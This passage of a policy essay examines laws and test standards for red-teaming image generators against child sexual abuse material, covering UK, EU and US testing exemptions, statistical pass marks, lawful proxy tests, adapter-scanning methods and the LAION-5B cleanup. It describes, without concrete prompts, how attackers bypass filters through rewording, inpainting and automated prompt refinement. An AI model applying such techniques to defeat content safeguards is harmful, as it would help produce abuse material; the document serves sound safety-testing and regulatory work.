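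Section 112 defines the prohibited material by listing offences. For England and Wales, the list covers photorealistic and non-photorealistic CSAM, intimate images of adults and extreme pornography. It also includes possession of a "paedophile manual", an offence that the same Act extends to guidance on making CSAM with AI. A tester's detailed record of how they got past a filter could count as such guidance, so without a defence, both running the test and keeping the report might be crimes.

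The Act does not restrict who can apply for permission to test. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) mentions AI developers and charities such as the IWF, and the government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) adds officials in the Home Office or other departments. A company could therefore be allowed to test its own product. This would help it fix weaknesses but would not give a regulator an independent result.

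The regulations may let the Secretary of State attach conditions to an authorisation, change or withdraw it, and charge fees to recover the cost of running the scheme. They may also make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but not the individual authorisations. The memorandum justifies not requiring approval for each authorisation on the grounds that the conditions are technical and need to be updated quickly. That is reasonable, but the conditions will largely determine whether the scheme is safe, and section 111 does not require the Secretary of State to publish them.

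Section 111 took effect on 29 June 2026, but only as a power to make rules. Ministers still have to write the regulations, consult the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities on devolved matters, win Parliament's approval and authorise each tester. As of early December 2026, the public record shows no regulations or authorised testers. A British developer who generated a test image today would therefore probably be in no better legal position than in 2025.

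The scheme also can't protect anyone from foreign law. If an authorised tester in London prompts a model in an American data centre, the image is made in the United States, where a British minister's permission does not bind prosecutors. Testers could avoid this by running a copy of the model in Britain, but only if the provider agreed to supply the weights.

### The EU's "without right" defence

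In the EU, a tester has to satisfy two sets of rules. The AI Act prohibits certain systems and uses, while each member state's criminal law determines whether making an image during a test is an offence. The 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to punish producing or possessing CSAM "without right". This phrase lets countries allow legitimate activities, such as police work or research, but doesn't oblige them to allow any particular one.

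Under Recital 13 of the European Union's amending regulation, the AI Act's CSAM prohibition likewise should not prevent the supply or use of a system where a "without right" defence applies under national law. The recital's examples include red teaming and evaluation to assess whether a system complies with the prohibition.

The recital's weakness is the phrase "under national law", because the same test on the same system could be lawful in one country and a serious crime in another. If a country's criminal code bans making CSAM "without right" and leaves the courts to interpret the phrase, a tester there could cite recital 13 as good evidence that evaluation is legitimate. If a neighbouring country's code lists the people who may handle the material, such as police officers and hotline staff, testers there are not on the list, and a recital to an AI regulation can't add them.

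This affects regulators as well as companies. The authority that enforces the AI Act in a member state may be a product safety or telecoms agency with no police powers. Unless national law permits such an agency to run these tests, its staff could commit an offence while checking a provider's compliance. Without that permission, the agency would have to ask the police to run the test or rely on evidence that involves no illegal images.

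The recital's example also covers only tests of compliance with the prohibition. An academic studying how image models learn to combine concepts would find it harder to rely on this example than an evaluator checking a named product would. Member states could fix these problems by adding an express testing defence to their criminal codes. A common rule in the revised directive would be better, because providers sell the same system across the EU.

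### The United States

American testers have no comparable exemption. According to Kale and colleagues, intentionally generating CSAM with AI is illegal in the United States, so developers can't prompt for it directly. The Supreme Court's protection for some purely synthetic images is little help, because a tester can't know in advance whether an image will be obscene or resemble a real child. A model trained on photographs of actual victims may reproduce one of them even if the prompt doesn't ask for it.

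Federal law gives a defence to people who possess fewer than three illegal images and promptly destroy them or report them to the police. This suits someone who comes across an image by accident, but it does not cover producing images, and a serious test might involve thousands of prompts and could exceed the limit. Many states also have their own CSAM laws, so even with a federal exemption, testers could still be prosecuted under state law unless the exemption overrode it or the states adopted matching exemptions.

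Kale and colleagues ask policymakers to create a route for "vetted institutions" to evaluate models securely. In the United States, this route would have to fit the existing reporting duty, which might require a company with an authorised testing team to report its own test images to NCMEC. To avoid confusion like that over Amazon's training data, Congress would be wise to exempt test images from ordinary reporting or give them a separate label.

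### The risks of letting people test

Any exemption allows some people to make images that the law otherwise forbids. A person with a sexual interest in children might apply for the job. The images could also leak, along with the prompts that produced them. The prompts would be more useful to offenders than the images because they could be reused. Making any such image is also open to moral objection, especially if it looks like a real child.

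The moral objection is serious, but it is a better argument for strict limits than for a complete ban. A well-run test produces a few images that almost nobody sees, and it may lead a provider to fix a weakness that offenders could otherwise exploit thousands of times. The objection is hardest to answer when a test uses a real child's likeness, so the rules should forbid testers from uploading one. Lawful stand-ins can also reduce the number of direct tests, although somebody must show that their results predict those of direct tests.

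The British government promised to set up a group of experts to design safeguards against leaks and to protect researchers' wellbeing. The Act allows suitable conditions on testing but specifies none, so their quality will depend on the regulations and authorisations. An authorisation should at least name each staff member involved and require background checks. It should also require a log of every prompt and output so that a supervisor can spot someone generating more than the test requires. If the model can run locally, the authorisation should confine the work to computers with no internet connection. A hosted model has to be tested over a network, which makes encryption and control of the provider's own logs more important.

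Deleting the images quickly reduces the risk of a leak but destroys evidence. If a provider disputes the result, a court may want more than the tester's word that an image was illegal. Two authorised people could classify each image and record its hash before deletion, and the police or a hotline could keep the few images that an enforcement case depends on. The prompts need equally strict protection, so a regulator could publish the number of failures without publishing how testers caused them.

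According to the memorandum, a tester might seriously breach the safety conditions, and a criminal fine may be needed. A fine alone would do little to deter a large company. The regulations should also make the defence depend on following the essential conditions, so that a tester who took copies of images home would face prosecution for the underlying offence.

Kale and colleagues warn that testers exposed to CSAM can suffer trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder, and that the "psychological demands of adversarial assessment" add to the strain. Unlike moderators, red teamers have to think about how to get the system to make the material as well as look at it. Software can do much of this work by generating variations of prompts and sorting the outputs, so that people see only a sample and the doubtful cases, blurred or in black and white where possible. The sorting software makes mistakes,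 so some human review is still necessary. The reviewers need short shifts, access to counselling and the right to leave the work without damaging their careers.

### Optional or compulsory?

The British defence would permit companies to test but would not require them to. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to go further. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, argued that testing should be mandatory for AI developers, because otherwise child safety would depend on which companies chose to take part.

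Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, twice tried to add a related duty to the Act. Her first amendment, in Parallel Parliament's *All 9 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Crime and Policing Act 2026*, would have made online services assess the risk of being used to create CSAM. Services outside the Online Safety Act could have faced penalties of up to the greater of £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue. Her second version, in Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026), would have given providers two working days to report a risk and 14 days to agree on steps to reduce it. Neither version expressly required providers to generate illegal images. The Lords rejected the second by 145 votes to 121, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

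In Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), Kidron argued that the defence gave companies "permission, not obligation". Another peer added that a legal duty to assess the risk would help the parents of victims to sue for damages. Companies' incentives are another reason for a duty, because those that volunteer for testing will mostly be those that already take the problem seriously. A careless company has good reason not to test, since a bad result would be evidence that it knew about the danger.

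Lord Hanson replied that Kidron's duty would duplicate the Online Safety Act, create legal uncertainty and divert police resources from catching offenders. He said the government would instead bring more AI services under that Act. Kidron answered that officials had told her this would cover only chatbots. If she was right, the duplication argument fails for any image generator outside the Act. The point about police resources is stronger, but Parliament could have addressed it by giving the whole job to Ofcom.

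The Conservative opposition asked what standard the assessments would have to meet and what would happen if a company did a superficial one. Kidron thought Ofcom and the government could settle this in guidance once the duty existed. Legislation often works this way, but until the guidance arrived, a company could comply with a few pages of general assurances.

Ministers have also resisted compulsory testing of advanced AI models in general. In December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, warned that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it legislated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). His warning is less persuasive for abuse material, because providers that sell in the EU already need adequate safeguards there, and a British duty to check those safeguards would add relatively little.

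Requiring every provider to generate CSAM would be reckless, because it would spread illegal images across hundreds of companies, many too small to vet staff or secure the results, and expose far more people to the material. This is a better argument against compulsion, but it applies only to that method of testing. The law could instead require every provider of a capable image system to assess the risk and test its safeguards with lawful content, and leave any direct test of whether the system can produce CSAM to a few authorised laboratories. A regulator would order a direct test when the provider's evidence was unclear or pointed to a serious weakness, and the provider would have to cooperate.

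## What a test standard must specify

A test standard is a written procedure that lets two competent testers independently examine the same system and reach comparable results. Without one, a provider could correctly report that its image editor passed red teaming after an afternoon of English prompts, while an authority could correctly report that the same editor failed after a month of skilled attacks. A common procedure matters even more if providers test with lawful content and only a few authorised laboratories try to generate CSAM, because somebody has to compare the two sets of results.

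### Fixing the conditions

A hosted image service combines model weights, filters, hidden instructions and default settings, and the provider can change any of them at any time. Testers should therefore record the version of each part as well as the date. An outsider's ability to check that customers receive the same version depends on how much access the outsider has.

The standard must also list the ways a user can reach the model, such as typing a prompt, uploading a photograph, repainting part of a picture or sending requests through the programming interface. A safeguard that works on one route may not work on another. Mai and colleagues cite research in which repainting part of an image brought back nudity that developers had apparently erased from the model. They also describe a video benchmark that pairs harmless text with a harmless picture, because the combination can still produce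 harmful output.

The EU has 24 official languages, and a prompt filter trained mostly on English may miss slang in Hungarian or Maltese. Machine-translating an English list of test prompts produces translated English slang instead of the words Hungarians use, so native speakers should write at least part of each language's list.

A test standard must also specify the attacker's skill. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) simulated two attackers, each trying to get a particular lawful picture from an image model. One picked at random from 900 prompts that the researchers had written to a template. The other had a language model repeatedly rewrite a prompt based on the results. On one model, the first attacker needed 12 attempts for a 95% chance of success, and the second needed 9.

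Kale and colleagues found a much larger gap in small experiments on combining a hair colour with glasses. A model whose training data included 750 pictures of glasses produced the combination about once in 1,000 outputs under ordinary sampling. A similar model, tested with another hair colour, had only 250 such pictures in its training data but produced the combination more than a quarter of the time when the researchers actively steered it. They call the rate under ordinary sampling propensity and the rate under steering capability. A regulator needs to know which of the two a failure rate measures.

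In tests of the EU's safeguards duty, the simulated attacker may reword requests, keep trying and use known tricks, but may not fine-tune the model. Under the amending regulation, safeguards are expected to withstand known misuse, so the standard needs a confidential list of known attack methods, kept up to date, and a limit on testers' hours, accounts and computing power.

The standard must also specify how many attempts testers make and whether the service's account limits stay on. With the limits on, the test resembles one user's experience, but a suspension after ten refusals would end it before the testers have measured much. A better approach is to switch the limits off, measure the failure rate, and then calculate what a user could achieve with them on.

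A person or software has to judge each output, and software often gets it wrong. On one set of images, the most sensitive automatic child detector that Creţu's group tried found 94% of the pictures containing children but wrongly flagged 35% of the others. Human raters in the same study scored, from −3 to 3, how confident they were that a picture showed a child wearing glasses. They did not always agree, although this is far easier to judge than whether a picture is sexual. The researchers counted any score above zero as a success for the attacker, and a stricter cut-off would have made the same model look safer.

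The standard should set a rule for disagreements and require testers to check the judge against pictures whose correct label they already know. Testers should not use the provider's own output filter as the judge, since it would miss the same pictures it had already let through.

A test standard must specify when to retest, because results go out of date. A new model, a changed filter, an added feature such as photo upload, or a credible report of a new way round the safeguards should each trigger a retest. Small repairs should need only a short test of the affected part, because a full retest each time would be expensive and might discourage providers from making repairs quickly. Offenders keep learning even if the provider changes nothing, and Kale and colleagues warn that this quickly makes fixed benchmarks outdated. Testers should keep some prompts secret and replace them regularly, because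 a provider could otherwise just block the phrases used in the test.

Finally, the test needs a set of lawful requests, such as medical illustrations and pictures of families on a beach. Otherwise, a service that refused to draw people at all would get a perfect score.

### Testing with lawful stand-ins

A proxy test replaces the illegal content with lawful content that has a similar structure. Creţu and colleagues used a child wearing glasses, with "wearing glasses" standing in for sexual conduct. They chose glasses because, like nudity, glasses can change how recognisable a person is and whether viewers see the person as a child. The test relies on the inference that a model that easily combines "child" with "wearing glasses" can probably also combine "child" with sexual content, provided it has learned both.

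Nobody has confirmed that inference, and Creţu and colleagues could not check it because generating CSAM is illegal where they work. Their pictures all include faces, and any bodies are clothed, whereas offenders may want images without faces to prevent identification. Mai and colleagues add that a model may represent the illegal content differently in its weights, and that offenders may customise models in ways the proxy doesn't imitate.

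A more basic limitation is that this proxy measures only what the model can draw, because no commercial filter blocks pictures of glasses. The EU's duty concerns the whole system, including the filters around the model. A provider could get closer to testing the whole system by temporarily setting its filters to treat glasses as forbidden, using the same type of classifier and a similar amount of training data, and counting how many pictures get through. That would test the filtering machinery, but still not the actual rules against abuse material.

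For intimate images of adults, the stand-in is much closer to the real material because consenting volunteers can supply the photographs. Mai and colleagues cite an audit that tested whether 155 face-swap services would put a face into a nude image. About 70% did. One attempt is enough to test services like those, and elaborate statistics are necessary only for better-protected products.

A bad result in a proxy test is stronger evidence than a good one. If the model combines the lawful concepts easily, its provider should have to explain why sexual content would be different. A good result may mean that the safeguards work, or only that the model is bad at drawing glasses. Kale and colleagues raise the related concern that safety benchmarks may track a model's general ability instead of its safety. As a control, testers should first show that a comparable model without the safeguard can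 produce the proxy picture. Creţu's group did this by training each model twice, once with the safeguard under test and once without it.

Nobody can yet convert a proxy failure rate into a CSAM failure rate. Authorised laboratories could find out how well proxies work by running both kinds of test on the same systems and comparing the results. Mai and colleagues recommend using the British testing exemption for this once it is operating. If the systems that do worst on the glasses test also do worst on the CSAM test, a regulator could use the proxy test, which is cheap and lawful, to decide which systems need direct testing.

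### Assessing a model without making pictures

Non-generative assessment infers from a model's internal properties whether someone specialised it for abuse. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026), by a team from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, presents such a method for LoRA adapters, which users upload to model-sharing platforms in huge numbers.

Gaussian probing attaches an adapter to its base model and starts the usual denoising process from random noise, without a prompt. At each step, a program records activations, the numbers that pass through the model's inner layers, and then averages them over all the steps and many random starts. This average is a compact description of how the adapter changes the model's behaviour, and the program never turns it into a picture. A simple classifier then learns to separate the averages of harmless, adult and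 CSAM adapters. This suggests that training on abuse material shifts a model's internal responses in a consistent direction, whatever prompt a user might later type.

The researchers first trained 2,000 adapters of their own, half on harmless pictures and half on adult pornography, to test whether Gaussian probing detects content or merely quirks of the training data. A rival classifier that read the raw weights could often tell one harmless dataset from another, so it had partly learned quirks. On two of the three base models, Gaussian probing could hardly separate two harmless datasets but still separated harmless from adult ones.

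The main test used about 1,000 harmless and adult adapters from a public platform, and CSAM adapters held by authorised organisations. The method detected all 18 CSAM adapters for the first base model, all 34 for the second and all 74 for the third. It wrongly flagged under 1% of the harmless adapters for the two smaller base models and 4.2% for the largest. It also labelled about 2% to 4% of the adult adapters as CSAM, although some of those labels may be correct, because the adapters' makers could have included CSAM in the training data.

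These results are very good, but the samples were small. A method that missed 15% of CSAM adapters would still catch all 18 about one time in twenty, and one that missed 4% would catch all 74 about as often. The CSAM adapters also came from a different source than the rest. Adult adapters on the public platform tended to differ from harmless ones in technical settings as well as content, and if the same is true of CSAM adapters, the classifier may have learned some of those settings. The researchers designed the method to avoid this, and tested it by rescaling the weights of adult adapters to hide such differences. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the raw-weights classifier's score fell from 0.92 to 0.83, while that of Gaussian probing rose slightly, from 0.92 to 0.94. They tried no other way of hiding the differences, and did not test rescaling on CSAM adapters.

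False alarms would be a practical problem at scale. One platform reports that its users train hundreds of thousands of adapters a month. If a scanner wrongly flagged 1% of 200,000 harmless adapters, staff would have 2,000 false alarms to sort out. A flag is therefore a reason to hold back an upload and investigate, but it is far from proof that the adapter's maker committed a crime.

The method may also be less clearly lawful than its name suggests. It runs a suspect adapter through the denoising steps, which can leave a compressed version of an image in the computer's memory, even if nobody decodes it. Mai and colleagues note that official guidance in Britain and the United States treats data that can be converted into an image as equivalent to the image. It is unclear whether this applies to an undecoded by-product, and a laboratory would want to know before scanning thousands of suspect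 files. In Britain, possessing a CSAM image generator is an offence, so the laboratory would need legal protection just to hold the files.

A second method reads the adapter file directly, without running the model. Africa, Heine and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute use it in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026). An adapter stores its changes to each layer as a matrix, Δ*W*. The researchers calculate the matrix's leading left singular vector, the direction in which the adapter pushes the layer's output most strongly. They join the vectors from several layers and train a simple classifier on the result. The vector records only direction, so it stays the same when the whole adapter is made stronger or weaker.

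Africa and colleagues trained 957 adapters on lawful subjects such as faces, birds, landscapes and textures, and used no illegal adapters. The classifier sorted them into seven categories with a score of 0.976 on the same scale. Within the 300 face adapters, it separated children, youths and adults with a score of 0.993. It did no better than chance at predicting technical settings such as the learning rate, which suggests that the vectors reflect the subject.

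Detecting CSAM adapters requires more than recognising that an adapter concerns children, since a parent might train one on family photographs or an illustrator on pictures for a school book. The method's usefulness for CSAM depends on the assumption that a detector trained on lawful features such as age will also work when an offender combines them with sexual content. Gaussian probing has at least been tested on real CSAM adapters. A platform could scan every upload with the method that needs less computation and use Gaussian probing on the suspicious ones, but nobody has yet shown how well that combination works.

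Neither method can replace a test of a general image service, because both look for specialisation, meaning that someone trained an adapter towards a type of content. A base model can become capable of producing CSAM through concept composition, without any such training. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave base models to future research and exclude combinations of individually harmless adapters. Under the EU's rule, non-generative evidence is most useful for showing that a modified model had an unlawful purpose, and helps little in judging whether a general service has adequate safeguards.

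### What a clean run proves

Suppose testers make *n* independent attempts to get a prohibited picture, or its lawful stand-in, and all of them fail. The true success rate per attempt, *p*, may still be above zero. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which is very close to 3/*n*. At any higher rate, at least one attempt would succeed in more than 95% of such tests.

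After 3,000 tests with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. At that rate, a user who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The calculation assumes a perfect judge. If the judge recognises only 80% of prohibited pictures, testers observe failures at a rate of 0.8 × *p*. A clean run then limits 0.8 × *p* to 0.1%, so *p* could be as high as 0.125%, and the persistent user's chance rises to 71%.

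| Clean tests | Upper bound, perfect judge | Chance of success in 1,000 tries | Upper bound, judge catches 80% | Chance of success in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | almost 100% | 1.25% | almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 0.125% | 71% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% | 0.0125% | 12% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% | 0.00125% | 1.2% |

The judge's 80% detection rate is also an estimate. If the judge detected 40 of 50 known pictures, its true rate could easily be 70%, which would make the bound 0.14%. A standard should specify both the number of tests and the number of known pictures used to check the judge.

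Independent test attempts are hard to achieve. Testers who run 30 prompts 100 times each make 3,000 attempts, but if success depends mostly on the wording, they have really tested only 30 cases. If no attempt succeeds, they can conclude only that fewer than about one in ten wordings would work. Dividing 3,000 different prompts equally among the EU's 24 languages leaves 125 for each, so even with no successes, the upper bound on the success rate in any single language is 2.4%. Readers would not see these weaker bounds in a report that gave only the overall figure.

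Providers could also exploit chance. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. A provider that does 20 such runs and publishes only the best has a 64% chance of getting at least one clean run. Testers should register each run before it starts and report all of them. A provider that finds and fixes a failure deserves credit, but it then needs to test again with new prompts, because a clean result on the old ones shows only that it fixed those.

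### Why random sampling says little about a determined attacker

The upper bound describes an average over the prompts the testers sampled from, but an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random. Suppose one wording in 10,000 succeeds half the time and the others never work. The average success rate is then 0.005%, and a random sample of 3,000 prompts has an 86% chance of producing no abuse material. But anyone who learns the wording that works has a 97% chance of getting a picture within five tries. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) notes that users discuss new ways around safeguards in forums, so one person's discovery quickly spreads.

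Even against an attacker who guesses at random, testers must make about as many clean attempts as the attacker they want to rule out. If *n* clean tests bound the rate at 3/*n*, an attacker facing that rate needs about *n* attempts for a 95% chance of success. At ten seconds per picture, a script makes 3,000 attempts in a little over eight hours.

Creţu and colleagues suggest expressing security as time. Let *t*<sub>1</sub> be the time needed to adapt the model, *t*<sub>2</sub> the time to make and check one picture, and *Q* the number of attempts needed for a chosen chance of success. They would call a system secure if *t*<sub>1</sub> + *t*<sub>2</sub> × *Q* exceeds some long period, such as 20 years. For a hosted service, where the user adapts nothing, *t*<sub>1</sub> is zero. At ten seconds per picture, 20 years is about 63 million attempts, and testers would need roughly that many unsuccessful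 attempts to demonstrate this level of security by sampling alone. The measure still has the advantage of including account limits. A cap of 50 pictures a day would spread 3,000 attempts over two months, unless the attacker opened more accounts.

The researchers caution that their measure has limits. If an attacker needs only a handful of attempts, the safeguard is plainly too weak. But needing many attempts doesn't show that it is strong enough, because offenders may have plenty of time and computing power, and testers can't try every prompt and every random starting point. Any assurance covers only the methods that the testers tried.

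A standard needs a directed search as well as a random sample. In the directed search, skilled testers and automated tools have a fixed number of hours to look for any method that works, then repeat each promising method to measure its success rate. The random sample estimates what happens in ordinary misuse. The directed search gives some idea of what a capable attacker would find, but no formula converts "200 hours without success" into a probability. The significance of that result depends on the testers' skill, so their report should describe their experience and the methods they tried, with the details kept confidential.

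### Numbers for "reproducible" and "reliably"

The EU's rule does not quantify "reproducible" or "reliably", so a standard would have to. The figures below are only illustrations.

A standard could call a method "reproducible" if it succeeds in at least 1% of attempts. At a 1% success rate, a user would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 69 attempts, which a patient person could make without a script. A second tester could check the claim with up to 300 attempts, which would produce at least one success 95% of the time at that rate. In direct tests for CSAM, every success creates another illegal image, so the tester should stop after two or three successes. Testing a method that works half the time would then take only a handful of attempts.

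No finite number of tests could prove that a service never produces abuse material, so "reliably" can't sensibly mean "always". A workable reading would have two parts. First, a random sample of attempts should support an upper bound on the success rate that is low enough for the number of tries the service allows. If a user can make 1,000 attempts before the provider steps in, and the acceptable chance that any of them succeeds is 5%, testers need about 58,000 attempts with no detected success if the judge is perfect, or 73,000 if it catches 80% of successes. Software can run that many tests using lawful proxies for abuse material. Second, a directed search of a stated length should find no reproducible method, or the provider should fix any method found and pass a fresh search.

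The first part rewards providers for limiting accounts. If a service suspended users after 100 attempts, about 5,800 clean tests would support the same claim. This seems right because such limits reduce the danger, but testers should check how easily a suspended user can open another account.

### Fixed thresholds or expert judgement

Fixed numerical thresholds would resolve most of the complaints about vague terms, because providers and authorities in every EU country would know them in advance. But any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and a provider that has met it has little reason to go further. A single threshold also treats all failures alike, although a realistic image of child abuse is far more serious than a borderline swimsuit picture. Kale and colleagues describe a dilemma for standards in general, where narrow requirements soon become outdated and broad ones could lead to inconsistent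 enforcement.

Generating abuse material can remain a crime even when a model passes the test, so a pass mark above zero does not officially tolerate such material. The provider must still correct any misuse that it observes or that others report. The mark only determines how much evidence an authority needs before it concludes that the safeguards were inadequate. A pass mark of zero would penalise providers for testing more, because a provider that runs a million tests is more likely to record a failure than one that runs ten.

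Expert judgement copes better with new attacks and unusual products, and it can take severity into account. But experts disagree, and a provider can usually find one who supports its position. A panel that gives no reasons is also hard to challenge in court.

The standard should probably fix the test procedure but treat the pass mark as a rebuttable presumption. It would set the sample size, the attackers' budget, the checks on the judge and the reporting rules, so that experts at least argue about the same measurements. A provider that exceeded the permitted rate would have to show that its safeguards were still adequate. A provider that stayed below it could still lose if an authority found a reproducible method of bypassing the safeguards that the test had missed. Experts would decide such cases and explain their decisions in writing.

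The standard could also set more than one pass mark. 5Rights Foundation's *IEEE Standard for Online Age Verification* describes a 2024 standard with four levels of confidence (asserted, standard, enhanced and strict). An image standard could require stronger evidence from a service that edits photographs of people for millions of users than from a small tool that draws logos. The levels should depend on risk rather than company size, because a nudification app with two employees can do great harm.

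### The state of standardisation

The closest thing to a dedicated standard is P3462, a project on safeguards against child sexual abuse in generative models. IEEE, the international engineering association behind the Wi-Fi standards, approved the project in March 2024. It covers development, deployment and maintenance, for open and closed models and for any type of data. According to Thorn, which led the effort to set up the working group, the group voted in September 2025 to send its draft to ballot. In July 2026, IEEE's *Enabling Trustworthy Digital Experiences for Children* still listed P3462 without a year of approval. The same list included a project for a standard on AI systems that affect children, also without a year.

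Even after approval, P3462 will be an IEEE "recommended practice", which advises but does not set mandatory requirements. Its stated subject is how to build and run a model safely. Its guidance would help an authority decide whether a provider's measures match the state of the art, but a recommendation to carry out red teaming doesn't specify how many attempts are enough or who judges them.

In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 100-4, an overview of technical approaches to synthetic content. Creţu and colleagues cite it as one of the sources recommending that developers filter training data. It surveys possible measures but does not set a pass mark. In 2026, Kale and colleagues still list standardised assessment for AI-generated CSAM as an open problem, and they want governments to fund bodies such as NIST to organise public benchmarking of safety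 technology. No standard evaluation datasets exist, because almost nobody may lawfully hold the material they would contain.

The UK AI Security Institute has contributed research, including the adapter scanner and the study by Mai and colleagues. That study treats the validity of proxies as unresolved, and a test protocol built on proxies would depend on their validity. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Certification can show that a company has procedures for dealing with risk, but it does not provide a failure rate for a particular image generator.

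In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing technical standards to support the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The work is late, and according to the European Union's amending regulation, the delay has made compliance more burdensome than expected. Even finished standards would not fill the gap, because following an official harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity with the Act's rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, but not with the prohibitions in Article 5. A provider that passed a future test for abuse material could use the result as evidence that its safeguards were adequate, but an authority could still disagree. The Commission could give such a test more practical weight by referring to it in the guidelines it is now drafting.

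## Evidence that safeguards work

A test of a complete system gives its failure rate on the day of the test, but doesn't show which safeguard kept the rate down or whether it will stay down after the next update. To find out, a regulator needs the provider's records on each safeguard. Many of these records show only that a safeguard exists, such as a written policy, a contract for a hash list or a filter that is switched on. Showing that the safeguard reduces harm requires comparing the system's output with and without it.

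### The LAION-5B discovery

The best-known failure of data cleaning involved LAION-5B, a set of more than five billion captioned links to pictures on the web, which the German non-profit LAION published. Developers used parts of it to train the Stable Diffusion image models. LAION had screened the set before release with what it later called "rigorous filters". Its leaders knew that the scraping might pick up CSAM anyway, according to public chats that 404 Media reported.

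In December 2023, Thiel checked the dataset with exact and perceptual hashes, classifiers, and a search for images resembling suspect ones (*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*). The search found hundreds of known abuse images and new candidates, which outside organisations then verified. Some came from mainstream social media, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

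LAION withdrew the dataset and spent eight months cleaning it with help from the IWF and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. LAION (2024) lists what each set of hashes matched.

| Source of the hashes | Number of hashes | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All sources, without duplicates | | 2,236 |

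A developer that had screened the data against only the IWF's list could truthfully have reported that it used a recognised hash list and found 18 matches. A record of hash matching is therefore of little use unless it specifies the lists, their dates and the type of hash.

LAION treats 2,236 as an upper limit on the number of links to abuse material its partners knew about, and thinks many of the links were dead. The figure doesn't count abuse images that no hotline had assessed. It also leaves out altered copies, because LAION matched exact hashes.

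LAION had already given the pictures in its dataset an automatic score for unsafe content, and the overwhelming majority of those matched to known CSAM scored above 0.99 out of 1. A developer that used this score to drop everything above 0.95 would have removed nearly all the known CSAM without a hash list.

Cleaning the list of links did not change models that developers had already trained. Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford team wanted anyone with a training set built from LAION-5B to delete it or have an intermediary clean it. The team also wanted hosting platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion.

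### Why clean data leaves the capability

Even a model trained on perfectly cleaned data could combine what it learned from separate pictures. Kale and colleagues demonstrated this ability, called concept composition, with lawful portraits of celebrities. They trained small image generators on 4,000 pictures of blonde people without glasses and a varying number of pictures of non-blonde people with glasses. The models could generate a blonde person in glasses even though no training picture showed one.

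When the number of training pictures of glasses rose from 750 to 1,000, the share of outputs that combined the two features rose fifteenfold, to 1.5%. This sharp rise is mildly encouraging for data cleaning, because a filter that gets below the threshold could make accidental combinations rare. But when the researchers steered a similar model towards black hair first and glasses second, 64 pictures of glasses were enough for a 9% success rate. Somebody running the model at home can steer the denoising steps this way, but a user of a hosted service normally can't. Nobody knows where the threshold lies for a large commercial model.

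Developers have found it hard to remove either pictures of people or sexual content from training data without ruining the model. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier model whose developers removed all pictures of people. The model could no longer draw people, which made it safe but of little use to most customers. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 instead left out pictures that scored high for sexual content, but other researchers still got explicit images from it.

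Creţu's group tested the remaining option, removing images of children from the training data. They compared more than 20 automatic detectors and chose one that combined a vision model with a search of the captions for 556 words and phrases. They then trained image models from scratch on two datasets, with and without the filter, and asked people whether the generated images showed a child wearing glasses, their lawful stand-in for CSAM.

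| | Smaller dataset (CC3M) | Larger dataset (LAION-Face) |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Share of child pictures detected | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| Child pictures left, estimated | at least 9,800 | about 519,000 |
| Attempts for a 95% chance of success, template prompts | 12 | 9 |
| Attempts for a 95% chance of success, automatically improved prompts | 9 | 7 |
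| Average apparent age without the filter | 7.6 years | 7.4 years |
| Average apparent age with the filter, template prompts | 15.0 years | 15.4 years |

Kale and colleagues cite this study as evidence that the combination persists after 94% of child images are removed, but that figure applies only to the smaller dataset. On the larger one, the same detector missed about one child image in eight, leaving half a million. A regulator should therefore ask how many child images remain as well as what percentage the filter removed.

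The filter made raters less confident that the pictures showed a child wearing glasses, and it made the children look more than seven years older on average. But an apparent 15-year-old is still a child in law, and an attacker can make a dozen attempts in a few minutes. As a side effect, models trained on the filtered data drew older-looking mothers, and the LAION-Face model had more trouble drawing playgrounds.

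Creţu's models were small, and the researchers tested the filter without any other safeguard. They expect the filter to work less well on commercial datasets, where it would miss far more pictures of children. They conclude that it gives limited protection to a hosted model and none to a model that users can fine-tune.

Removing known CSAM is still worth doing, because a model trained on a victim's photographs may reproduce that victim's likeness, and survivors strongly object to any such use. But this is a minimum, and a clean dataset is poor evidence that a model can't produce abuse material. Better evidence would be the detector's results on a labelled sample, an estimate of how many images it missed, and a comparison like Creţu's between models trained with and without the filter.

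### Refusal training

Refusal training changes how a model responds to a harmful request. If a chatbot passes requests to an image generator, the developer can train the chatbot to decline harmful ones. The developer can also train the image generator to produce something harmless when a prompt calls for a forbidden concept, a method researchers call concept erasure.

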